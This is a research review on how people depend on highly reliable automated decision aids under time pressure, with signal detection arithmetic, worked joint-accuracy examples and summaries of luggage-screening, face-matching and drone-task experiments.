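# Time pressure, dependence on a highly reliable automated aid, and joint performance

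## What dependence, time pressure and aid-alone performance mean

An automated decision aid classifies a case, such as an X-ray image or a pair of faces, and shows its verdict to a person, who makes the final decision. Researchers who study such aids compare the score that the person and aid reach together with the score the aid would have reached alone. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, simulated an airport screener's work in this way, and one of their trials ran as follows.

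Each trial starts with the aid's verdict, a dot shown for half a second that is green for "no threat" or red for "threat item". After 1.5 seconds, the full X-ray image of a bag appears for 0.2 seconds, and a countdown starts in the corner, from five seconds for one group of participants and ten for the other. The image then turns grey, and the participant looks for a gun or a knife by uncovering it piece by piece with a small window that follows the mouse. A coloured frame and a line of text keep the aid's verdict in view. The participant presses one key for "target" or another for "no target", and may disagree with the aid. If the countdown runs out first, the trial counts as "no target" and the program moves on to the next bag.

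People working with an accurate aid often overrule it when it is right. In *Leaving money on the table*, participants fell furthest short of the best possible use of an aid when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The first experiments with deadlines, among them *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, suggested that time pressure could be a partial remedy, because hurried participants followed the aid more. According to the abstract of *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, operators in one of those early studies did worse than the automation itself when they had enough time, but equalled or exceeded it under time pressure. This summary combines the claim that time pressure raises dependence on the aid with the claim that the joint score then reaches or passes the aid's own. The first can be true while the second is false, and treating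 evidence for one as evidence for both often causes confusion.

### The terms

The operator is the person who makes the final decision. Many papers call the aid a decision support system, or DSS. Its reliability is the share of cases on which its verdict is correct. In this report, "highly reliable" means a reliability of about 90% or more that is also higher than the operator's accuracy without the aid. The second condition is needed because a 90% aid is of little use to an operator who already gets 95% right.

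In a detection task, each case either contains a target or does not, and the response either reports a target or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) applies the usual names for these outcomes to an alarm that is meant to sound when a gauge leaves its safe range. An alarm during a failure is a hit, silence during a failure is a miss, an alarm without a failure is a false alarm, and silence without a failure is a correct rejection. The same names apply to the operator's final decisions. The hit rate is the share of target cases answered "target", and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-target cases answered "target".

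Unaided performance is how well the operator does the task without the aid. Joint performance is the score of the operator's final decisions with the aid. Aid-alone performance is the score the operator would get by accepting every verdict from the aid. Experimenters can compute it from the list of verdicts without testing anyone.

Dependence is the extent to which final decisions follow the aid's verdicts. A departure is a final decision that differs from the aid's verdict, so fewer departures mean more dependence. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer divides dependence into compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the aid signals a target, and reliance is refraining from action when it signals none.

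The split matters because an aid's two verdicts are rarely equally trustworthy. The aid used by Rieger and colleagues was 85% reliable overall, short of "highly reliable" in the sense above. In each block of 60 bags, half of them with a target, it produced eight false alarms and one miss. Of its 37 "target" verdicts, 29 (78%) were right, compared with 22 of its 23 "no target" verdicts (96%). An operator who understood this aid would doubt a "target" verdict much more readily than a "no target" one, and a single figure for dependence would hide that difference.

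Researchers use "compliance" and "reliance" loosely. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) uses "compliance" for following advice on which way to turn a ship, although that task has no target to detect. Other authors use "reliance" for any kind of dependence.

Studies also measure dependence differently. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures compliance and reliance as the percentages of the aid's "target" and "no target" verdicts, respectively, that screeners followed. This measure is simple, but agreeing with an aid doesn't prove that the aid influenced the decision. If an operator who never looks at the aid is right 80% of the time, the aid is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will still agree on 77% of cases (both right on 76% and both wrong on 1%). If a deadline then cuts the operator's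 own accuracy to 70%, agreement drops to 68%, even though the operator still ignores the aid. An agreement rate that stays level under time pressure can therefore hide an increase in the aid's influence. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* avoids this problem by measuring how far the aid's cues shift people's decisions from those they make unaided.

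### Sensitivity and criterion

That shift is a change in the criterion, a term from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) explains the theory for aided decisions. On average, the observer gets more evidence for a target in cases that have one than in cases that don't, but the amounts vary and the two distributions overlap. The observer answers "target" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff, the criterion. A low (liberal) criterion produces more hits and more false alarms than a high (conservative) one.

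Sensitivity is how well the decisions separate target cases from the rest, whatever the criterion. If both distributions are normal with the same spread, the usual measure is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 is chance and, in Bartlett and McCarley's gloss, a d′ of 5 is nearly perfect. The position of the criterion is

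c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

with negative values for a liberal criterion, positive values for a conservative one, and zero for no bias.

The luggage aid, for example, flagged 29 of 30 bags with a target and 8 of 30 without one, for a hit rate of 96.7% and a false-alarm rate of 26.7%. The z values are 1.83 and −0.62, which give a d′ of about 2.46 and a c of about −0.61. Rieger and colleagues used a variant of the sensitivity measure and a correction for extreme rates, and got 2.59 and −0.564. Both calculations show that the aid is fairly sensitive and strongly liberal. They made it liberal on purpose, because designers of safety equipment usually prefer false alarms to misses.

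Accuracy and d′ can rank two performers differently. An unbiased person with a d′ of 2.2 classifies 86% of cases correctly when half the cases contain targets. The aid has a higher d′ but classifies only 85% correctly because it is biased. A claim that an operator and an aid together "outperformed" the aid is therefore incomplete unless it states the measure used.

### What the clock limits

Time pressure is a limit on viewing or responding time short enough to affect how people do the task. How short that is depends on the task. In the studies collected in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people comparing two faces at their own pace took five to six seconds on average, so a ten-second limit would leave most decisions unaffected, while a two-second limit would affect nearly all of them.

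One way to apply time pressure is to limit how long operators can see an image, though they may be allowed to answer later. In one of the face-matching studies collected there, accuracy without an aid was about 60% when the faces were visible for 0.2 seconds and nearly 90% when they were visible for two seconds or without a limit. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, likewise limited the time for inspecting an X-ray image, to 4.5 seconds in one condition. Limited viewing reduces the evidence operators can gather, but they may still have time to think about the aid's output.

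A response deadline covers the time for looking, weighing the aid's verdict and pressing the key. One face-matching experiment asked participants to respond within two seconds in some blocks and within eight or ten in others, and accuracy fell in the two-second blocks. Such a request can be milder than a program that moves on when time is up, since a late answer may still count. With a hard cutoff, researchers must decide how to score unanswered trials. Rieger and colleagues counted them as "no target" and told participants so. One participant in the five-second group then let the time run out on empty bags instead of responding.

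A visible countdown is separate from the time limit itself. The luggage task had both a countdown and a hard cutoff, so participants had less time and were constantly reminded of it. Someone who faces the same cutoff without a clock has to learn the pace from experience, and may at first answer too late or much too early.

Studies also differ in where the time limit falls relative to the advice. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) treats the time for initial observation and the time for the final decision after the suggestion as two separate variables. Pharmer and colleagues' ship task limits the time for the final decision. The recommendation arrives 16 seconds into the scenario, and the participant then has eight seconds to pause the scenario and choose a manoeuvre. In the luggage task, the verdict came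 before the image, so participants already knew it when they searched the bag during the countdown.

These arrangements could plausibly have opposite effects. Limiting observation time leaves people with weak evidence of their own, and so with more reason to defer to the aid. When the limit begins with the advice, people may already have decided, and haste may simply keep them from changing their minds. Rieger and Manzey found that an aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice followed the person's own assessment. Two experiments with the same five-second limit can therefore test rather different things.

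### When departures pay

When a task has two possible answers and the operator answers every trial, simple arithmetic is enough to determine whether the operator's departures from the aid's verdicts help or hurt joint accuracy. Let r be the aid's accuracy, J the joint accuracy, D the share of all trials on which the operator departs from the aid's verdict, and q the share of those departures that are correct.

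With only two answers, every departure reverses the outcome. If the aid was wrong, the departure corrects it, and this happens on a share Dq of trials. If the aid was right, the departure spoils a correct verdict, and this happens on a share D(1 − q). Everywhere else the final decision is exactly as good as the aid's. So

J = r + Dq − D(1 − q) = r + D(2q − 1).

An operator who never departs from the aid has D = 0 and scores r. An operator can beat the aid only if q exceeds one half, meaning that more than half of the departures are correct. The formula does not depend on psychological assumptions or on errors being independent.

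Here is what it gives for an aid with r = 95%, counted over 1,000 trials.

| Departures (D) | Correct among them (q) | Errors of the aid corrected | Correct verdicts overturned | Joint accuracy (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| 15% | 20% | 30 | 120 | 86% |
| 5% | 10% | 5 | 45 | 91% |
| 15% | 10% | 15 | 135 | 83% |

The second row can represent an unhurried operator, who corrects 30 of the aid's 50 errors but also overturns 120 of its correct verdicts. The joint score is therefore nine points below the aid's.

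Time pressure can change this result in two ways. If hurried operators depart from the aid's advice less often, the loss can shrink even when the remaining departures are of poorer quality, as in the third row. If they depart as often as before but with less evidence for each departure, the loss grows, as in the fourth. The outcome depends on whether the drop in the number of departures outweighs the drop in their quality. For example, when q falls from 20% to 10%, the joint score improves only if D drops from 15% to below 11.25%.

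As long as q stays below one half, though, making fewer departures can raise the joint score towards r but not past it. When experimenters report that hurried operators outscored the aid, either most of the remaining departures must have been correct or the result is noise.

An operator who is good at the task can still have a q of only 10% or 20%, because the aid is so seldom wrong. The operator in the earlier example is right 80% of the time, ignores the aid and makes independent errors. This person disagrees with a 95% aid on 23% of trials, but is right when the aid is wrong on only 4% of all trials. So q is 4/23, or about 17%, and the operator is wrong in about five in six disagreements. At 70% unaided accuracy q falls to 11%, and for someone who reverses the aid's verdicts at random it is 5%, the aid's own error rate.

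With a poor aid, the same formula shows that departing from the aid can raise joint accuracy. Dixon and colleagues gave one group of participants an alarm that was right on only 60% of trials. It never gave a false alarm, but it stayed silent during 32 of 40 failures. Participants went along with only 5% of those misses, but also departed from 18% of the correct silences. These rates give a D of 47% and a q of about 81%, for a joint accuracy of 89%, far above the aid's 60%. Another group had a perfect alarm, so q had to be zero, and their departures, on about 5.5% of trials, only lowered accuracy.

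*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, a study of face matching, attributes the shortfall of aided participants to leaving system errors uncorrected and overturning some of the system's correct decisions. In the formula, only overturning a correct decision can push the joint score below the aid's own score. An uncorrected error leaves the joint score where the aid alone would have put it, but correcting it would have helped offset losses from overturned decisions.

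The calculation of J assumes that the operator answers every trial, which may not hold in experiments with deadlines. If the experimenters score a missed deadline as an error, they must also subtract from J the share of trials that were left unanswered and on which the aid was right. If a missed deadline counts as "no target", as in the luggage task, a slow response after a red dot counts as a departure from the aid even though the participant didn't choose to depart from it, and a slow response after a green dot counts as agreement.

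### The best possible use of a 95% aid

We can calculate exactly how much an operator could add by using a highly reliable aid perfectly, under certain assumptions. Targets appear in half of all cases, and misses and false alarms are equally bad. The aid shows only yes or no, and it is right 95% of the time on both target and non-target cases. The operator's evidence follows the equal-variance model described above, and given the true state of the case, the operator's errors are independent of the aid's.

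The ideal operator then uses two criteria, a liberal one after a "target" verdict and a conservative one after "no target". Bartlett and McCarley call this the contingent-criterion model and credit it to Robinson and Sorkin (1985). A supplement to a later study, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, gives the formulas.

An unbiased operator's accuracy is the area under the standard normal curve below d′/2, so an operator who is 80% accurate without the aid has a d′ of 1.68. If zero is set midway between the target and non-target distributions, target cases centre on +0.84 and non-target cases on −0.84.

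If the aid's verdict is "target", the odds of a target are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, before the operator looks at the image. The operator should depart from the verdict only if the image is more than 19 times as likely to arise without a target as with one. In this model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is d′ times the distance from zero. The cutoff is therefore −ln 19/d′ = −2.94/1.68 = −1.75. After a "no target" verdict, it is +1.75.

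A cutoff of −1.75 is so extreme that even a typical non-target image, at −0.84, does not look empty enough to justify overruling the aid. About 18% of non-target images fall below the cutoff, along with about 0.5% of target images. Over 10,000 cases, the aid makes 500 errors, and the ideal operator corrects 91 of them. The operator also overturns about 45 of the aid's 9,500 correct verdicts, so joint accuracy is 95.5%. In the formula for J, D is 1.4% and q is 67%.

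For an operator with 70% unaided accuracy, d′ is 1.05 and the cutoffs move out to 2.81 on either side. This operator should overrule the aid in about one case in a thousand. Over 10,000 cases, the operator would correct roughly six of the aid's errors and overturn roughly four of its correct verdicts. Joint accuracy would be 95.0%, practically the same as the aid's alone.

So the operator can add very little to the aid's performance. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, found the same pattern across a wide range of sensitivities. Two equal partners with a d′ of 1 each can reach about 1.3 together, but a person with a d′ of 1 who joins an aid with a d′ of 2 can raise the joint d′ only to about 2.06. Their approximate formula for the best joint d′, fitted to their computed values, assumes that the aid's criterion is set to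 suit the partnership. For the 80% operator here, it would give 95.8%, which is a little too high.

The possible loss in joint accuracy is much larger than the possible gain. Suppose the 80% operator shifts the criterion in the right direction after each verdict, but only half as far as the aid's reliability warrants. The operator then overturns a verdict when the contrary evidence reaches about 4.4 to 1, which most people would consider strong. Departures from the aid rise to 6.5% of cases, 37% of them are correct, and joint accuracy drops to 93.3%, below that of the aid alone. Meyer and Kuchar make the general point that when one partner is much more sensitive than the other, small errors in the weight given to the aid lower performance by more than perfect cooperation could raise it.

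The calculation also gives a standard for judging behaviour under time pressure. Suppose a deadline cuts an operator's unaided accuracy from 80% to 70%. Ideally, the operator would then depart from the aid's advice on 0.1% of cases instead of 1.4%, and joint accuracy would fall by less than half a percentage point. A rational operator would therefore depend more on the aid under time pressure, at least when the time limit weakens the operator's own evidence. Someone who departed from the advice too often before the deadline was imposed may even score better under it.

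An aid that displays how strong its evidence is, instead of a bare yes or no, leaves more room for improvement. The operator can then distinguish a verdict that barely crossed the aid's threshold from one that was never in doubt, and reserve departures for the former. If the operator weights both sources of evidence optimally, the sensitivities combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

d′ (joint) = √(d′ (operator)² + d′ (aid)²).

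An aid that is 95% correct has a d′ of 3.29. Combining it with an operator who is 80% correct (d′ of 1.68) gives a d′ of 3.70, or 96.8% correct. With an operator who is 70% correct (d′ of 1.05), the combined d′ is 3.45, or 95.8% correct. The 80% operator could therefore improve on the aid alone by 1.8 percentage points in this case, compared with half a point with yes-or-no verdicts.

All of these figures are probably too generous, because they assume that operator and aid fail independently. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the two often draw on correlated information. A knife that lies edge-on under a laptop, for example, may be hard for both the screener and the software to find, so the screener is least able to help on the bags where the software is wrong.

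## How people used reliable aids before time pressure was tested

### Unhurried people and good aids

In many early experiments on decision aids, participants could take as long as they liked to answer. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes several that used the same task. Students viewed about 200 slides of army terrain for three quarters of a second each and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was present. About half the slides contained one. A "contrast detector" displayed its result as the word "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one.

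In one experiment, students received the detector's verdict before answering, and the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The students' error rate was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that misuse (relying on an aid when one should not) was more common than disuse (failing to rely on it when one should). But a 90% reliable aid is right nine times as often as it is wrong. If these error rates are treated as plain proportions and applied to that aid, students would have overturned correct verdicts on 11.7% of trials and repeated the aid's errors on 2.7%. They would have been wrong on 14.4% of trials, against 10% for the aid alone. This estimate is rough because the rates are averages over the three groups and come from a signal-detection analysis, not simple counts.

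In other experiments, students saw the detector's decision only after making their own. At the end, some students learned how many errors they and the detector had made. All of them then chose whether their own decisions or the detector's would count in ten randomly drawn trials, with each correct decision earning them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons. Even among students who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% chose their own decisions. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues (1999), 67% chose their own after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

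A student who refuses to stake the whole payment on the detector might still follow it on a doubtful slide, so these percentages don't show how often students departed from its advice. *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems* (Swanson, 2010) summarises a study by Wiegmann (2002) that looked at agreement trial by trial. Participants who agreed with an 80% reliable aid most of the time were about 80% accurate and outscored those who agreed with it less often.

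### Why people held back

One explanation is that people like to stay in control. Dzindolet and colleagues asked students to justify their choice in writing. Of those whose detector had made about as many errors as they had, 71% wrote that they would earn no more by relying on it. That would explain indifference, but not why they favoured themselves. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that deciding for oneself gives an illusion of control. McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula (1998), in *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability*, cite an experiment in which participants had an aid for identifying targets on water. The aid was better than they were in open water and worse in narrow channels. Most preferred to decide for themselves when to use it, although they performed better when the system decided.

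People may also remember the aid's errors better than its many correct verdicts, because each mistake is a surprise when they expect a nearly flawless aid. Students who knew that the detector was imperfect still predicted an average of only 14 errors in 200 trials, whereas those who expected advice from a previous participant predicted 46. According to Swanson's review, users who believe they have spotted a target that the aid missed stop trusting it, even if they have been told it will outperform them. Errors on easy cases probably reduce trust the most, since people can recognise them without feedback.

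A third explanation is that people overrate their own judgement. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people compare the aid's perceived reliability with their own, which they tend to overestimate. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Feedback about the detector's better record reduced disuse in a later experiment, as this explanation predicts, although the 81% figure shows that it did not persuade everyone. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested the same idea with a statistical equation. Their participants judged from five cues whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide, and could look at the predictions of an equation that classified 77% of cases correctly.

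### Probability matching

People can also lose accuracy without distrusting the aid or overrating themselves. Suppose someone repeatedly guesses which of two outcomes will come next, and one comes up at random 70% of the time. Always guessing that outcome gives 70% correct. People often guess it on only about 70% of trials, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. Psychologists call this probability matching. Bartlett and McCarley cite studies that found probability matching in aided tasks where operators saw the aid's output but none of the underlying data.

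A person who uses matching with a 95% accurate aid follows its verdict on a random 95% of cases and reverses it on the rest. Over 10,000 cases, the aid is right 9,500 times. The person keeps 9,025 of those correct verdicts and overturns 475, while correcting 25 of the aid's 500 errors. That gives 9,050 correct answers, or 90.5%. In the formula for joint accuracy, D and q are both 5%.

Bartlett and McCarley use a milder version, in which the operator follows the aid on a random 95% of cases and relies on their own judgement on the other 5%. An operator who is 80% accurate unaided, with errors independent of the aid's, then scores 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 80% = 94.25%. This is less than one percentage point below the aid's own 95% accuracy, whereas reversing the aid's verdict on a random 5% of cases lowers accuracy by 4.5 points.

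If a deadline led either kind of matcher to accept every verdict from the aid, their score would rise to 95%. So time pressure could help even people who have no useful evidence of their own, just by stopping them from varying their answers.

### What research on hurried decisions suggested

Psychologists had studied time pressure for decades, but mostly in tasks without an aid. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) reviews this work. Most participants were students choosing between hypothetical apartments or gambles. The review describes three main ways people adapt to time pressure: working faster, attending to less information, and switching to a simpler decision rule. None of these leads to one clear prediction about how people would use an aid.

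Someone who works faster tries to do everything as before in less time. In an aided task, the operator still inspects the image and gives the aid the same weight. Dependence should change little as long as the operator can keep up. When the deadline is too short for that, the operator's own evidence gets worse, and joint performance should fall if the weight on the aid stays the same.

Filtering means attending to the information that seems important and ignoring the rest. Wright (1974) found that hurried people concentrated on negative information about their options, whereas Svenson and colleagues (1990) found that they favoured positive information. Maule and Summers attribute the difference to which kind of information mattered more in each study. By the same reasoning, time pressure should make operators depend more on the aid if they consider its verdict the most important information,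 but stop using it if they trust the image more.

Switching to a simpler rule could also improve or reduce accuracy, depending on the rule. People who weigh all the evidence for and against each option when they have time may, under time pressure, choose by the single most important attribute, a rule called "take the best". Payne and colleagues (1993) found that such shortcuts can give better results than careful weighing when time is short, because people may run out of time before they finish weighing. An operator who always accepts the verdict of a 95% accurate aid will be right 95% of the time, while one who goes by the image alone will be right perhaps 70% of the time under a deadline. Betsch and colleagues (2004) found that hurried people also fall back on habit, so an operator who is used to overruling the aid might keep doing so.

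Maule and colleagues (2000) found that people who filtered more tended to accelerate less, which suggests that individuals prefer one of these ways of adapting. The same deadline could therefore raise dependence in some operators and leave it unchanged in others, and averaging across operators would hide this difference.

There was also reason to expect operators to depend less on an aid under time pressure, because consulting it takes time. McFadden and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirlik (1993) in which participants flew a simulated helicopter while monitoring four others and occasionally entering strings of commands. They could have let an autopilot fly while they typed, but nobody adopted that strategy. Kirlik attributed this partly to the fact that engaging the autopilot usually took longer than a step of the typing. The prediction applies best when operators must request advice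 or read an explanation, and much less when the aid is a coloured dot they can take in at a glance.

Studies gave mixed evidence on whether people use automation more when their workload is heavier. Swanson cites an experiment by Harris and colleagues (1993) in which participants used automation no more during busy periods than at other times. McFadden and colleagues found greater use in a task where participants tracked ships on a display and could assign some to an automatic tracker. With more ships to track, most participants used the tracker continuously, whatever its reliability. Some also missed errors by a reliable tracker even when they had feedback and enough time to correct them. These results show that a harder task can increase dependence without making it more selective, although a heavy workload differs from a deadline on a single decision.

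### The base-rate experiments of 2004

*Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004) tested more directly whether time pressure could improve simple predictions. Each of its two experiments used two cues, and participants learned from experience how often each outcome followed each cue. The researchers compared choices with and without time pressure after each cue, making four comparisons in all.

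In one of the four comparisons, people under time pressure predicted the more likely outcome more often and performed better, as would be expected if time pressure reduced probability matching. In two others, time pressure changed how often people chose each outcome but did not affect their performance. This can happen if, for example, both outcomes are equally likely after a cue, because every mixture of guesses then does equally well. In the fourth comparison, time pressure made performance worse.

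The researchers proposed that these choices reflect a single shortcut, cue matching, in which people pick the outcome that corresponds to the cue, regardless of how accurate the cue is or how common the outcome is. If hurried operators treated an aid's output this way, they would accept it whether the aid was right 95% or 60% of the time, and would benefit only from the more accurate one. The experiments do not show that operators would do this, because the participants had no image to inspect and so never had to choose between a cue and what they could see for themselves.

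### The shortfall without a deadline

Later experiments confirmed that people underuse good aids even without time pressure. In Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments from 2017, participants judged whether a random pattern of dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. An aid with a d′ of 3, and therefore 93% accuracy, gave its answer first, and the pattern stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Calculated from the average hit and false-alarm rates, participants' accuracy was about 84% alone and 90% with the aid, which was still about three points below the aid alone.

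Bartlett and McCarley then calculated the d′ each participant would have reached under each of seven rules for combining their own judgement with the aid's. The table gives the average difference between the d′ under each rule and the participants' actual d′ in the three experiments. A positive number means the participants did worse than they would have done under the rule.

| Rule for the joint decision | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 |
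|---|---|---|---|
| Average both sources of evidence, weighted by sensitivity | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Average both with equal weight | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Set the best criterion for each verdict | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Answer "target" if either says so | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Leave every decision to the more sensitive partner | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Probability matching (milder version) | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
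| Settle disagreements by coin flip | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 |

If participants had left every decision to the more sensitive partner, they would usually have accepted all the aid's verdicts. They did worse than this rule would have allowed in all three experiments, though in the third the difference narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for a credible effect. Their sensitivity was closest to the level that probability matching predicts, but their criterion did not fit that strategy, because their answers favoured the aid's verdicts much less than matching would require. They probably overruled the aid more often than they would have under probability matching, but chose when to do so somewhat better than chance.

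The aid in the first experiment also displayed the strength of its evidence as a number, which in theory gives the operator more room to improve on the aid. Participants gained 0.48 in d′ from that aid and 0.55 from the plain yes-or-no aid in the second experiment, a difference well within the noise. The third experiment displayed the numbers again, awarded points for correct answers and deducted points for errors, but the shortfall remained. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, the same researchers changed the format of the aid's cues, and this did not change dependence either. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* replicated the shortfall against such benchmarks with a security-screening task.

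The shortfall also grows with the aid's reliability, as in *Leaving money on the table*. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2020), people used an aid almost optimally when its accuracy was close to chance and very inefficiently when it was highly reliable. The doctoral thesis *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) points out that the best strategy with a nearly useless aid is to ignore it. People who give such an aid little weight therefore come close to the optimum, even if they understand it no better than a reliable one.

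*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) found a shortfall in a task where people gather evidence over time. On a simplified radar screen, participants moved their own ship step by step and watched six others. One of the six was hostile, either closing in on them or copying their movements. Participants had to identify the hostile ship and its behaviour, and could make up to 35 moves before answering. From the sixth move on, an aid highlighted the ship it rated most likely to be hostile.

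In earlier versions of the task, people were right about 50% of the time without an aid and 75% of the time with one that was 87% accurate. Part of the 12-point gap between aided people and the aid reflects the scoring, because an answer had to be right about both ship and behaviour, and the aid highlighted only a ship. Participants who chose the right ship also named the right behaviour 93% of the time, so a score of 75% implies that they chose the right ship on about 81% of trials. By this estimate, about half of the gap came from choosing the wrong ship.

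Participants chose the highlighted ship on 87% of all trials and on 71% of those where the aid was wrong. Patton and colleagues take the lower figure as evidence against simple probability matching, because someone matching probabilities would follow correct and incorrect highlights equally often. The two percentages imply that participants rejected about one correct highlight in ten. Participants stopped after about 16 moves on average, although in simulations the aid needed about 24 to approach its best accuracy of 94%. Half of the participants also saw a line of text explaining why the aid had highlighted the ship. They rated their trust in the aid somewhat higher than the others did (5.49 against 5.03 on a seven-point scale), but they were no more likely to follow it and no more accurate.

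## The first experiments with deadlines, 2008–2010

Stephen Rice, a psychologist then at New Mexico State University, and his colleagues asked whether people would make better use of a reliable aid if they had less time to overrule it. They presented a four-page paper, *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure*, at the 2008 meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in New York. Rice and David Keller published a further study in 2009. According to *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, hurried operators in the 2009 study "equaled or exceeded" the automation, while those with enough time tended to ignore its advice.

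The result was surprising because people who answer faster usually make more mistakes, a pattern known as the speed-accuracy trade-off. Rice and Keller's participants faced the same trade-off, but their joint score with a highly reliable aid still improved. The researchers thought this happened because hurried people "complied" more, apparently in the loose sense of following the aid's advice in general.

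Later in 2009, Rice, Keller and two colleagues tested the idea in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*. Participants looked for targets in a simulated drone task while an automated aid gave a diagnosis. The researchers varied the aid's reliability and the time available. According to the abstract, participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had "more time to evaluate the recommendations", so the time limit seems to have covered weighing the advice as well as searching the image. The extra dependence helped when the aid was highly reliable, but joint performance suffered under time pressure when it was not. The researchers described this as "a potential technique for eradicating the problem of under-dependence" on highly reliable aids.

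### Why a deadline might raise dependence

McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, summarise Rice and Keller's explanation as a change of strategy, in which people under time pressure process information hurriedly and so decide more by intuition and less by deliberation. McGuire and Bernkopf point out that a deadline may also cause stress, and that either the stress or the lack of time could produce the change. *Time pressure heuristics can improve performance due to increased consistency* (2012) offers another explanation, that haste makes people's answers less variable.

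McGuire and Bernkopf tested stress without a deadline. Their 80 participants, mostly active-duty military personnel, predicted the next number in a repeating sequence of ones, twos and threes. They chose a number, saw the choice of an "AI partner" and then gave a final answer. Before the main task, half of them went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory procedure that exposes people to social evaluation they can't control. The procedure raised their anxiety scores and their levels of the stress hormone cortisol. But across all participants, stress had no significant effect on how often they switched to the partner's answer when it differed from their own. Men who did not know they were earning money for correct answers switched to the better partner less often after the stressful procedure.

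This makes stress alone a less likely explanation for Rice's results, although guessing a sequence is quite different from searching an image. Another possible explanation, suggested by the response times, is that overruling a good aid takes longer than accepting its answer. Participants took longer over their final answer when they kept their own choice than when they switched to the partner's, and the difference was clear among those who knew about the payments and were working with the better partner. If this holds generally, a deadline will often leave people too little time to overrule the aid, and dependence could rise without any change in what they think of it.

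### The same deadline with a good aid and a poor one

An invented example shows how a single change in behaviour could produce both of the drone study's results. Suppose an operator accepts the aid's verdict without looking at the image in a share *a* of cases, and judges the rest by eye without considering the verdict. If the aid's accuracy is *r* and the operator's own accuracy is *h*, joint accuracy is

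J = a × r + (1 − a) × h.

Suppose that without a deadline the operator accepts 40% of the aid's verdicts without checking them and judges the other cases with 80% accuracy. A deadline lowers the operator's own accuracy to 70%. The table shows how joint accuracy changes if the operator still accepts 40% of the verdicts unchecked, and if that share rises to 80%.

| Accuracy of the aid | No deadline, 40% accepted | Deadline, 40% accepted | Deadline, 80% accepted |
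|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 80% | 90% |
| 75% | 78% | 72% | 74% |
| 60% | 72% | 66% | 62% |

With the 95% aid, the deadline lowers joint accuracy by six points through poorer judgement, but the extra dependence on the aid raises it by ten, so joint accuracy goes from 86% to 90%. The deadline helps only if the share of the aid's verdicts that people accept rises from 40% to more than 64%. A smaller rise in dependence would still be a real effect of time pressure, but joint accuracy would fall.

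With the 60% aid, joint accuracy drops by ten points under the deadline, four from the extra dependence and six from the operator's poorer judgement. So the fact that people did worse under time pressure with an unreliable aid does not show that depending on it hurt them. The 75% aid is a clearer example. The extra dependence raises joint accuracy by two points, because the hurried operator is less accurate than the aid, but joint accuracy still falls by four points overall.

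In their account of Rice's experiments, Rieger and colleagues write that time pressure could improve performance if it made people follow the aid more strictly and the aid was more accurate than the human. As the example shows, the relevant comparison is with human accuracy under the deadline, because an aid that is worse than an unhurried operator may be better than a hurried one. An experiment needs a group that works under the same deadline without an aid in order to separate the harm caused by haste from the effect of dependence.

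Even with the 95% aid, the hurried operator in the example reaches only 90%. According to the drone study's abstract, the increase in dependence was beneficial to overall performance. That could mean an improvement of this kind, with the joint score still well below the aid's own. The main evidence that people went further and matched the aid is the phrase "equaled or exceeded" about Rice and Keller's study.

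### Could hurried operators have beaten the aid?

Operators can match the aid's score without any skill by accepting all its verdicts without looking at the images. If Rice and Keller's hurried participants did roughly this, their joint score would have matched the aid's almost exactly. The result would then show how much unhurried people lose by overruling a good aid, but not that people and aids work well together under time pressure, since the people would have contributed nothing.

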